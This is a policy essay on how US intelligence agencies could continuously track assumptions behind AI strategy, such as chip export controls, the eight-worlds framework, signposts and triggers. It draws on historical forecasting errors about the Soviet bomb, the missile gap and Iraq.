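# How intelligence agencies can track signs of AI progress and revise their strategic assumptions

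## Which assumptions about AI does national strategy rest on?

Governments now treat artificial intelligence as a matter of national security. They restrict sales of the chips that AI developers need, encourage the building of data centres, guard laboratories against spies and talk to rivals about the risks. Most of these policies take years to take effect, so their success depends on what AI is like by then. A strategic assumption is a belief about the future that a government's plans depend on, such as the belief that rivals cannot copy a country's best models quickly. Assumptions about AI are unusually likely to prove wrong, because the technology changes faster than most government planning and specialists disagree about where it is heading. Intelligence agencies do much of the work of checking these assumptions. Their job is to look for evidence that an assumption is failing and to tell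 leaders while there is still time to change the plan. In the United States, this job belongs to the intelligence community, a group of 18 agencies and offices that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates.

### What has to be true for chip controls to work

US controls on chip exports to China show how many beliefs one policy can depend on. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, changed the controls twice in 2026. In January it loosened them. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials began reviewing applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a seller must have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory and may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as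 it ships to customers in the United States.

In November the bureau also restricted remote access to American chips. Chinese companies could get around the existing restrictions by renting American chips in third-country data centres, and officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that they meant to close this loophole. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company based in China, or in another country under US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing speed. That is roughly 570 chips at the speed ceiling in the January rule, a small cluster by the standards of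 the largest developers.

The Commerce Department's rule on AI chips aims to hinder companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so the rule covers AI in general. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, predicted that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

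Export controls on chips can slow China's AI development only if computing power limits what a developer can build. The most capable general AI models at a given time are called frontier models. Developers train them by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. The total amount of calculation is the model's training compute. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories rely on scaling laws, under which performance rises at a predictable rate as models, datasets and computing power grow. If Chinese engineers can get the same result from fewer or older chips, the controls become much less effective.

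Chip controls work only if rivals also have no cheap way around the training run. A thief can copy the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to gain part of its ability at lower cost. Chip controls affect these routes only indirectly, because a copied model still needs hardware to run on. The November rule removed a control on exports of model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though the government had already said it would not enforce the Biden-era regulation that contained it. American policy therefore relies heavily on controlling hardware.

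A strategy of staying ahead in AI assumes that even a secure lead is worth having. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND study, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can yet assume this, since a country that follows quickly might gain most of the benefits. Controls aimed at training also matter most if Chinese developers want to train frontier models. If Beijing cares more about using existing models in factories and ministries, a chip shortage will still hurt, but it will not determine who leads at the frontier.

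Disagreements about policy are often disagreements about these assumptions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after the appearance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Participants faced the same scenario, but their advice differed according to what they assumed about the technology. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Real officials might behave differently, since advice given in an exercise has no real consequences.

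The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account of the chip controls, traces them to two ideas, that restricting hardware is a way to control AI development and that the United States should exploit "choke point" technologies. It names Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, among the people who adopted the second idea. Sullivan has since co-written a framework for making such beliefs explicit.

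### Three questions, eight worlds

Sullivan, now at Harvard, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who earlier built AI systems for the US government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They argue that every confident recommendation about AI rests on an unstated assumption about how the technology will develop, and that Washington should stop relying on a single assumption. They offer three axes of uncertainty instead of a forecast, where each axis is an open question with answers ranging between two opposites.

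Assumptions about the pace of progress range from superintelligence to bounded and jagged intelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and can repeatedly improve itself. "Bounded" means that progress hits limits, at least for a while. "Jagged" means that a system may be superb at mathematics or coding and still struggle with judgement, creativity or some kinds of physical work. If superintelligence is coming, even a narrow lead could be decisive, and vast spending at the frontier makes sense. Otherwise, the same money may do more good if spent on getting existing AI widely used.

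Sullivan and Feldman list several ways a rival could catch up quickly: espionage, leaked weights, distillation, and inventive training on older hardware. Catching up would be slow if frontier capability depends on things that are hard to copy, such as proprietary hardware, institutional expertise, unusual datasets and a deep pool of talent. A rival may copy a system's software in weeks but need years to match the infrastructure and people behind it.

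Assumptions about China's strategy fall between two extremes. At one extreme, Beijing races for the frontier, paying for massive training runs and competing laboratories. At the other, it concentrates on adopting and spreading AI while it waits to imitate American breakthroughs. Even in the second case, China might occasionally release a large model to signal progress and to spur the United States into pouring its resources into the frontier, so such a release would be only weak evidence that China is racing.

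Two answers to each of three questions give eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Policy that Sullivan and Feldman favour or consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project; tightest enforceable export controls; try for mutual restraint with Beijing |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Secure the lead, slow down where safety requires it, share selectively with allies |
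| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; strengthen cyber, biological and infrastructure defences; cooperate against rogue users |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Weigh holding back against using a brief lead to build defences; invest in robotics; spread American systems |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Steady research funding and industrial policy; fast adoption; export controls that do not block sales to partners |
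| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Entrench the lead; concentrate on safety, accountability and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American AI a core of foreign policy; openly release or widely license safe versions |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default infrastructure |

The value of chip controls varies widely across the rows of the table. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten them as far as officials can enforce. World 3 differs only in that copying is easy, which weakens the case for controls to a degree that depends on the reason. Controls become essentially useless if China has built a viable alternative to American hardware, but they still give the United States more time if China relies on distillation or theft. In World 7 they offer less, and in extreme cases could set back the American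 effort to spread its own systems. The most drastic measure in the table, the Manhattan Project-style effort, appears only in World 1, so the argument for it depends on three claims about the future all being true.

Under this framework, policymakers should choose a base case, the world they think most likely, but be ready to change it. They should ask whether each proposal makes sense in that world, then hedge by looking for policies that work in several worlds or can be reversed, and by guarding against the worst outcomes even where those seem improbable. The government should also keep a plan ready to execute for each of the eight worlds.

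### Where the framework strains

Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that each axis is a spectrum and that catching up may turn out to be only somewhat hard. They also acknowledge that China may take a middle path, with different institutions pursuing different aims, which would raise the odds that it follows closely or even closes the gap unexpectedly.

The three axes influence one another, so an analyst cannot find the probability of each world by estimating the three answers separately and multiplying them. Whether China races, for example, depends partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would probably start racing "overnight". If so, Worlds 2 and 4 look more like passing phases than stable futures.

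American policy also affects the answers to these questions. Tighter export controls make it harder for China to catch up, so a Chinese lag may be a sign that the controls are working and would be a poor reason to drop them. The list of questions will probably change too. Other countries may come to matter as much as China, and if superintelligence comes within reach, the main question will be whether it is beneficial or dangerous.

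National strategy may also rest on an assumption about the balance between governments and companies. Sullivan and Feldman discuss this balance but don't make it one of their axes. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He also warns that the laboratories understand their technology better than the officials who regulate it do.

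Pavel and colleagues divided the uncertainty differently. Their eight scenarios combine two levels of centralisation in AI development (several actors race closely, or one leads) with four outcomes, in which AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. In "The New '90s", a single American lead restores US primacy. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China end up with roughly equal systems and the United States loses its old edge. The team interviewed 26 people and chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood. They also assumed that AGI is possible and transformative, which is close to what Sullivan and Feldman leave open. Only the centralisation half of this grid is much use to an agency tracking events, because the agency can see development concentrating in a few hands but learns the geopolitical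 outcome only afterwards. Centralisation also overlaps with the ease of catching up, since expensive computing favours a few large actors and a breakthrough that makes training cheap would let in many more.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four stages: the United States and China both pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. These stages could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unnoticed. The study also finds that China's approach to AGI is mixed and still developing, so whether China is racing is hard to answer with a yes or no. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out five scenarios for European policymakers, including one in which capabilities plateau.

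In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to escape the problem altogether. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, whatever course AI takes, through measures such as a more resilient AI industry and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This strategy depends less on forecasts than a crash programme would, but it still rests on the assumption that a country can come second and survive with its options intact, which might be false in World 1.

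### The job for intelligence agencies

Every strategy rests on assumptions, so someone has to monitor them. Sullivan and Feldman want the National Security Council to test policy against the eight worlds, and the intelligence community to track movement along the axes and "update the odds of each future accordingly". They also want senior officials to be ready to recommend changes when a different world begins to look most likely. They briefly give one example of what to track for each axis: the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly others replicate new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment. They don't specify measurements or a threshold for when a shift should count, so an agency given this task would have to devise most of the method itself.

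A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models, and scores over time give a rough picture of progress. The capability lag is the time between one group of developers reaching a score and another group reaching it, and it roughly indicates how hard it is to catch up. Both describe models that already exist, but planners who need years to build defences or change alliances want a leading indicator, an observable sign that tends to change before the outcome of interest does. Developers order chips, secure electricity and put up buildings before they train a large model, so a surge in construction can signal a stronger model well before anyone can test it. This evidence is less certain than a test result because the owner may use the finished data centre to serve customers instead.

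CNAS recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of frontier systems. In an older RAND planning method, which Pavel and colleagues drew on, planners write down the assumptions behind a plan and choose in advance the signposts that would show one of them is failing.

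## How does continuous updating differ from a one-off threat assessment?

Congress requires the US intelligence agencies to publish an Annual Threat Assessment, which is the closest thing the public has to an official American view of AI and of what rivals intend to do with it. The March 2026 assessment covers AI in little more than a page (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). It calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and says that China is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030.

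### AI in the 2026 assessment

That page addresses all three of Sullivan and Feldman's questions but settles none of them. On the pace of progress, the agencies expect AI's effect on every industry to grow in the coming years, which would be true whether or not superintelligence is near. On catching up, they warn that other powers' "robust progress" is challenging American advantages, but they don't estimate how far behind those powers are. On China, they report both the 2030 aim and a drive to spread AI at scale at home and abroad. These support opposite answers to the third question, and a planner would want to know which one Beijing favours when chips are short.

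The agencies also state as fact that leading in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, one of the assumptions Pavel and colleagues doubted in their RAND study.

The 2025 edition was much the same on China. It described a Chinese strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The deadline is now a year closer, but the new edition doesn't indicate whether China's chances of meeting it have risen or fallen. "Aims" describes an intention, which China could hold with a 5% or a 60% chance of success. Readers also have to guess whether a "global AI leader" differs from a "most influential AI power".

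Other judgements disappeared. In 2024 the agencies discussed how authoritarian governments might use AI for fake content, surveillance and coercion, and officials testified at length about election interference. Defense One found no meaningful mention of election interference or disinformation in 2026. The agencies may now think the threat is smaller, or they may still think it serious but have left it out under an administration that has wound down government work on disinformation. They didn't say which, though a policymaker would react very differently to each explanation.

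The format allows the agencies to be specific. Elsewhere in the same document, the intelligence community projects that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also judges that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the House intelligence committee that the agencies would update their view of Iran's missiles as the effects of American strikes became clear (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). On AI, she repeated the 2030 aim but made no such promise. The classified versions may well contain more, and the public text mainly covers threats in the next year, so it is a poor place to look for a forecast about 2030.

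### The rules analysts already work under

American analysts are supposed to do better than this in their ordinary work. They follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in its current form in 2015. An earlier version dates from 2007, after Congress ordered checks on the quality of analysis in response to the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The directive requires analysts who state how likely something is to choose their words from a fixed scale.

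| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are so wide that a judgement can rise from 56% to 79% and still be "likely". An agency that wants to track slow movement therefore has to keep the numbers as well as the words. Analysts must also separate likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. They might think it likely that Chinese developers will still lag in 2028 but have low confidence in that judgement, because much of the evidence comes from companies' own claims. To avoid confusion, they must not put a likelihood and a confidence level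 in the same sentence.

When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change their judgement. They should explain whether a major judgement differs from earlier ones and, if so, what new information or reasoning led to the change. ODNI relaxes this last rule for recurrent products such as daily crisis reports, in which analysts must note changes but need not confirm that an old judgement still stands. If the Annual Threat Assessment counts as recurrent, the agencies were free to repeat the 2030 aim without comment.

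Directive 203 therefore contains most of what continuous updating requires. The main thing it lacks is a schedule for checking indicators. If an analyst names an indicator in March, the directive doesn't require anyone to check it in June.

### Writing down the assumptions

Continuous updating makes these duties a routine that continues after a document is issued. It draws partly on warning intelligence, which American agencies developed after Pearl Harbor to detect preparations for an attack. Around 1948, analysts began listing the steps that the Soviet Union would probably take before starting a war. They call each expected step an indicator, and evidence that someone has taken it an indication. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, finds that "warning" can mean a mission, a form of communication or a mindset. A yearly document is mostly a form of communication,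 while the mission and the mindset require people to keep watching.

Pavel and colleagues drew on an older RAND planning method. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that RAND developed it for the US Army, whose planners had been relying on trends to predict a single most likely future.

The most important assumptions are often unstated. The RAND team found 23 assumptions, 8 of them implicit, in an Army concept for future warfare. It published a sample of 9 and judged only the implicit ones in that sample arguably important, such as the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective.

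Planners also have to decide what counts as an assumption. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes US joint doctrine, which distinguishes assumptions from facts, defined as information known to be true. Dewar and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their definition, because people often mistake firm beliefs for facts. They treat even an exact count of Iraqi tanks as an assumption, since the count relies on indirect measurement. By that standard, the claim about first-mover advantage in AI is also an assumption.

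### Finding the ones that could break the plan

A long list of assumptions is not much use until planners know which ones are both essential and fragile. An assumption is essential if planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false. It is fragile if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls essential assumptions "load-bearing" and gives the example of a romantic dinner, which depends on the other person being free. That assumption is fragile for a first date but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday.

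Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called a key assumptions check, which Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson popularised in their handbook of analytic techniques. A group goes through the assumptions behind a judgement one at a time, asks why it believes each one and when each would be false, and marks those it can't support.

People tend to test assumptions against a future that looks like the present. To avoid this, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to guess the Army's missions. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and important, and the team compared these with its list of assumptions. A similar exercise on AI might reveal concerns that a group would miss if it began with current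 benchmark scores.

### Choosing signposts and triggers

For each assumption that is essential and fragile, planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption has become more or less safe. Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, and they admit that making them unambiguous is usually harder. One peacekeeping mission, for example, would not prove that the United Nations had taken over America's role as the world's policeman.

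Royal Dutch/Shell successfully tracked early signs of change when it was considering a hugely expensive gas platform that made sense only if gas prices held up. Its planners worried that prices would collapse if Europe bought more Soviet gas, which they thought would require reformers to take over in Moscow. So they listed possible reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser, which gave Shell a warning without having to wait for gas prices to move.

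A trigger is a signpost value, fixed in advance, at which officials reopen a decision or take an action. Triggers are central to adaptive policy pathways, a method common in flood planning. Planners map out several sequences of measures and agree on the conditions for switching between them. A city might raise its embankments now and reserve land for a barrier that it will build only if the sea passes a certain level. The right value depends on how harmful it would be to act too early or too late.

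Setting triggers in advance matters because leaders may receive a warning and do nothing. On 15 November 1950, a US interagency committee gave substantial warning that China was likely to intervene on a large scale in the Korean War. Nobody halted the American-led advance or prepared defences against a Chinese offensive, which began on 26 November. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings range from full success to complete failure. On that view, Korea was a partial success because the analysts issued a warning, even though it did not help the soldiers.

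### Reviewing the evidence and recording the result

Warning analysts report daily or weekly, even when they have little to say, to make sure someone has examined every possible sign. AI strategy should probably be reviewed less often, perhaps every quarter and again after any major event. A yearly review is too slow. For example, the Commerce Department loosened its chip controls two months before the 2026 assessment came out and tightened them again eight months after.

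Reviewers should reread the accumulated evidence as well as the latest reports. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months. An analyst who looked only at August's reports would have missed that move, so warning analysts keep a chronology that orders events by when they happened, not by when the report arrived. They also learn not to rely on counting how many indicators on a list have been seen. Even before a real war, a country may take only a small fraction of the steps on a long list, and intelligence collectors will see fewer still, so someone has to judge what the sightings mean together.

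The last step is to log every revision with its date, the evidence and the reason. The log should also include reviews that changed nothing, even though Directive 203 does not require recurrent products to report unchanged judgments. Without an entry, nobody can later tell whether analysts found new evidence unconvincing or never looked at it.

### One AI assumption from start to finish

Agencies can test the belief that rivals cannot copy America's best models quickly only if it includes a date and a measure. A testable version might be "Through 2028, Chinese developers will take at least six months to match the best American models on an agreed set of tests." Six months is only an example, and planners would set the figure by working out how long a lead must last to justify the chip controls.

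The controls on training depend on this assumption, because they lose much of their value if copying is quick. The assumption could fail in several ways before 2029, and each needs its own signpost. Any of these signposts could be misleading.

| How the assumption could fail | Signpost | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or distillation | A Chinese model matches a new American ability within weeks | The Chinese team may have been working on the same idea already |
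| Better Chinese chips | A Chinese developer trains a frontier model entirely on domestic chips | The developer may exaggerate how much it relied on them |
| Cheaper training | Independent researchers reproduce a method that needs far less computing | American developers can adopt the method too, which may preserve their lead |
| Looser American controls | Washington allows more chip sales to China | Buyers may need months to receive the chips and put them to use |

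The analysts should also measure the lag directly. They could agree with policymakers that officials will reopen the decision on chip controls if the lag is below six months in two successive quarterly reviews. Requiring two reviews reduces the risk of reacting to one unusual model.

Suppose that at the end of 2025 the analysts think the assumption has a 70% chance of holding. They would then have several entries to write about the events of 2026. The probabilities below are invented, and real analysts would need a disciplined way to decide how much each piece of evidence should change their estimate.

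| Date | Evidence | Chance that the assumption holds | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | US officials begin considering sales of H200-class chips to China case by case | 64% | Chinese developers may get more computing power, though the rule caps shipments |
| March 2026 | The Annual Threat Assessment repeats China's 2030 aim | 64% | The agencies had already reported this aim in 2025, and it reveals nothing new about the lag |
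| November 2026 | US officials restrict remote access to large amounts of American computing power | 67% | Renting chips abroad becomes harder, but distillation and theft remain possible |

Under Directive 203, "likely" is the correct word for every line, so a reader who saw only the words would think nothing had happened.

The log would also help officials decide what to do about a weakening assumption. Dewar and colleagues distinguish shaping actions, which are meant to make an assumption hold or fail, from hedging actions, which prepare for its possible failure. Chip controls are a shaping action. Stronger cyber and biological defences would be a hedge, because they would still be useful if rivals caught up.

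### The case for a yearly text

A fixed yearly text makes it easier to hold officials to account. In March 2026 the heads of the main intelligence agencies had to appear before Congress and discuss that year's text. Outsiders can also argue over the same sentences. A review in The National Interest (2026) praised the agencies' analysis of cyber threats but criticised them for hedging on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. Defense One needed earlier editions to notice that disinformation had disappeared from the text. Outsiders could not check a continuously updated log if it stayed inside the agencies.

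But accountability also depends on making claims that can turn out to be wrong. By 2035, officials can compare the missile threat with the forecast of 16,000. The statement that China "aims" to lead in AI by 2030 could be true whether China succeeds or fails, so nobody can use the outcome to judge the agencies. The agencies could fix this within the yearly format by adding a probability and a definition of leadership.

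Another argument for yearly assessments is that they cause less churn. Getting 18 agencies and offices to agree takes time, and officials who hear a new number every month may stop paying attention. Cynthia Grabo, a career US warning analyst, includes the "cry-wolf syndrome" among the hazards of warning work in *Warning Intelligence*. Companies and allies also can't adjust to new export rules every quarter. Triggers remove much of this problem, because analysts can revise the odds often while policy stays the same until a signpost reaches the agreed value.

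Frequent updates can also falsely reassure analysts. Shortly before an attack, they may see few new preparations because the attacker has already finished most of them, and daily reports can then make it seem that the danger is passing. Analysts of AI could make the same mistake when a developer finishes its data centres and shows little new activity while it trains a model. A full yearly review of the evidence would help guard against this and give analysts a regular chance to add assumptions they had missed.

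There is little proof that tracking assumptions prevents surprises. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can show that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Even when a weak assumption is correctly identified, there may not be enough time to prepare for its failure. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The market turned down before the company had fully considered the alternatives, leaving it less surprised than it might have been but still not fully prepared.

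Secrecy limits how far the agencies could combine the two approaches in public. If they published estimates showing that China was less likely to stay behind, they would embarrass an administration that relies on chip controls and might show Beijing which of its efforts were working. Dewar and colleagues accept that organisations may have to review some awkward assumptions in private. The full log would probably have to stay classified, but the agencies could publish a few of its judgements in the yearly assessment, with the odds at the start and end of the year and the main reason for any change.

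## How well have agencies tracked a rival's technology before?

American intelligence agencies have often had to estimate how quickly a secretive rival could build a new weapon. Three of their worst errors are unusually well documented, because the government later declassified many of the papers and investigators compared them with what the rival had. In 1949 analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to arrive years later than it did. Around 1960 they forecast far more Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union built. In 2002 they concluded that Iraq was running weapons programmes it had abandoned. These cases show how agencies can keep an assumption despite evidence against it. They are famous because the agencies were wrong, so they can't show how often agencies get a technology right.

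### The Soviet bomb, 1949

American analysts first forecast the date of the Soviet bomb in October 1946, when they expected it between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, finds that their later forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 they thought it "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1950 but considered mid-1953 the most probable date (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Atomic Archive). The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project*, dated 1 July 1949, still gave 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

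The forecast depended mainly on uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2%. The Americans and British took control of supplies in other countries, and Western governments restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment. Analysts assumed that these restrictions were working, which Steury thinks is probably why they moved the expected date back to 1953.

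The analysts also used the American bomb project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States had first run in December 1942. The Americans had needed about two and a half more years to build a bomb, so the analysts set January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet one. But a country can move faster when another has gone first. Soviet scientists had help from captured German specialists and published American research, and they knew that a bomb would work. Spies in the American project saved them a year or two.

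The best evidence against the forecast came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. In January 1947 a source reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and only a nuclear programme could need so much of it. Analysts calculated that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June they acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but argued that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore to supply them.

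The analysts had dismissed the calcium evidence because of their ore estimate, even though that evidence was a good reason to doubt the estimate. They had based the estimate on pre-war geological surveys. By 1946 Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

In a covering note, the State Department called the July 1949 estimate the first in which reliable intelligence supported what had been "educated guesses". Analysts had proof of a large programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need, and signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium. They used this evidence to refine the earliest possible date but did not change the most probable one.

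The US Air Force had been routinely sampling the air for radioactive debris since the spring of 1949. On 3 September, five days after the test, a filter on one of its weather planes picked up traces between Japan and Alaska. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111 (Burr, 2009). More flights, rainwater samples and laboratory work showed that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. On 20 September, CIA analysts who had little contact with the scientific side of intelligence repeated the 1953 date. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

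Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That was generous even for the mid-1950 date, and the date the agency considered most probable was nearly four years out. On the scale American analysts use today, "remote" means a 1–5% chance. An agency that gives two dates without probabilities can defend whichever proves closer.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

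In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That November, American agencies projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Fears of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour grew.

The figure of 500 began as a forecast of bombers, according to a chapter by Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The Air Force had predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because it thought Moscow would need that many to attack its American targets. CIA economists studied the bombers' tail numbers and worked out that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. The agencies eventually dropped the bomber forecast, but Kaplan writes that Air Force analysts kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles. They had corrected the bomber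 forecast without questioning the assumption about Soviet aims behind it.

Evidence about Soviet ICBMs was thin and mostly negative. American radar in Turkey could observe Soviet tests, and the CIA had counted only six ICBM launches by the summer of 1958. U-2 spy planes photographed the test range but could not cover most of the places where the Soviet Union might deploy missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

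Analysts filled the gap by working out how many missiles Moscow ought to want. The State Department has since published the main estimates. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, from February 1960, based its judgement partly on calculations of what the Soviet Union would need for purposes such as destroying American bombers on the ground. That August, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* admitted that the agencies could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range. It still forecast hundreds of launchers by 1963, and the highest forecast was more than three times the lowest.

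| Estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |

The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which a CIA official prepared in May 1961.

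In August 1960, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence on the Soviet missile force consisted of "negative indications", and that his colleagues were overestimating the force because they dismissed this evidence as insufficient. He was right, but few people in the CIA or Air Force took the low figures seriously. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force would have weakened the Air Force's case for a large American one. Each service's estimate suited its own budget, so the Army's argument was easy to dismiss as self-interest.

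The first successful Corona spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, with more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. Later missions showed that many suspected sites had no missiles. In the summer of 1961, analysts identified real launch sites, which closely resembled installations at the test range. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had reported that spring that Khrushchev was bluffing.

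On 6 September the CIA told the White House that its June estimate was probably too high and explained why. According to *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (1961), analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union was steadily deploying its first ICBM. They now thought Soviet leaders had found the missile too cumbersome, deployed only a few and concentrated on developing a better one. Two weeks later the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even that may have been too high, since Military Periscope's *SS-6 Sapwood ICBM* puts total deployment of the first missile at four.

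Analysts believed they had good satellite coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, so they still had to guess about the rest. The Air Force dissented and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers. But the new forecast of 75–125 operational launchers by mid-1963 held up well. A later estimate in the State Department's historical records was 105–120 in October of that year. The agencies had also been right about medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. Their estimate of 250–300 launchers barely changed between June and September 1961.

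Later in the 1960s, analysts made the opposite error. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that they tended to forecast too few Soviet missiles because they failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States. Better photographs had improved counts of existing missiles, but forecasts still depended on beliefs about what Soviet leaders wanted.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

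In October 2002 the intelligence community told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and had restarted production of chemical ones. After the American-led invasion in 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. It also found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, calls the episode a major intelligence failure.

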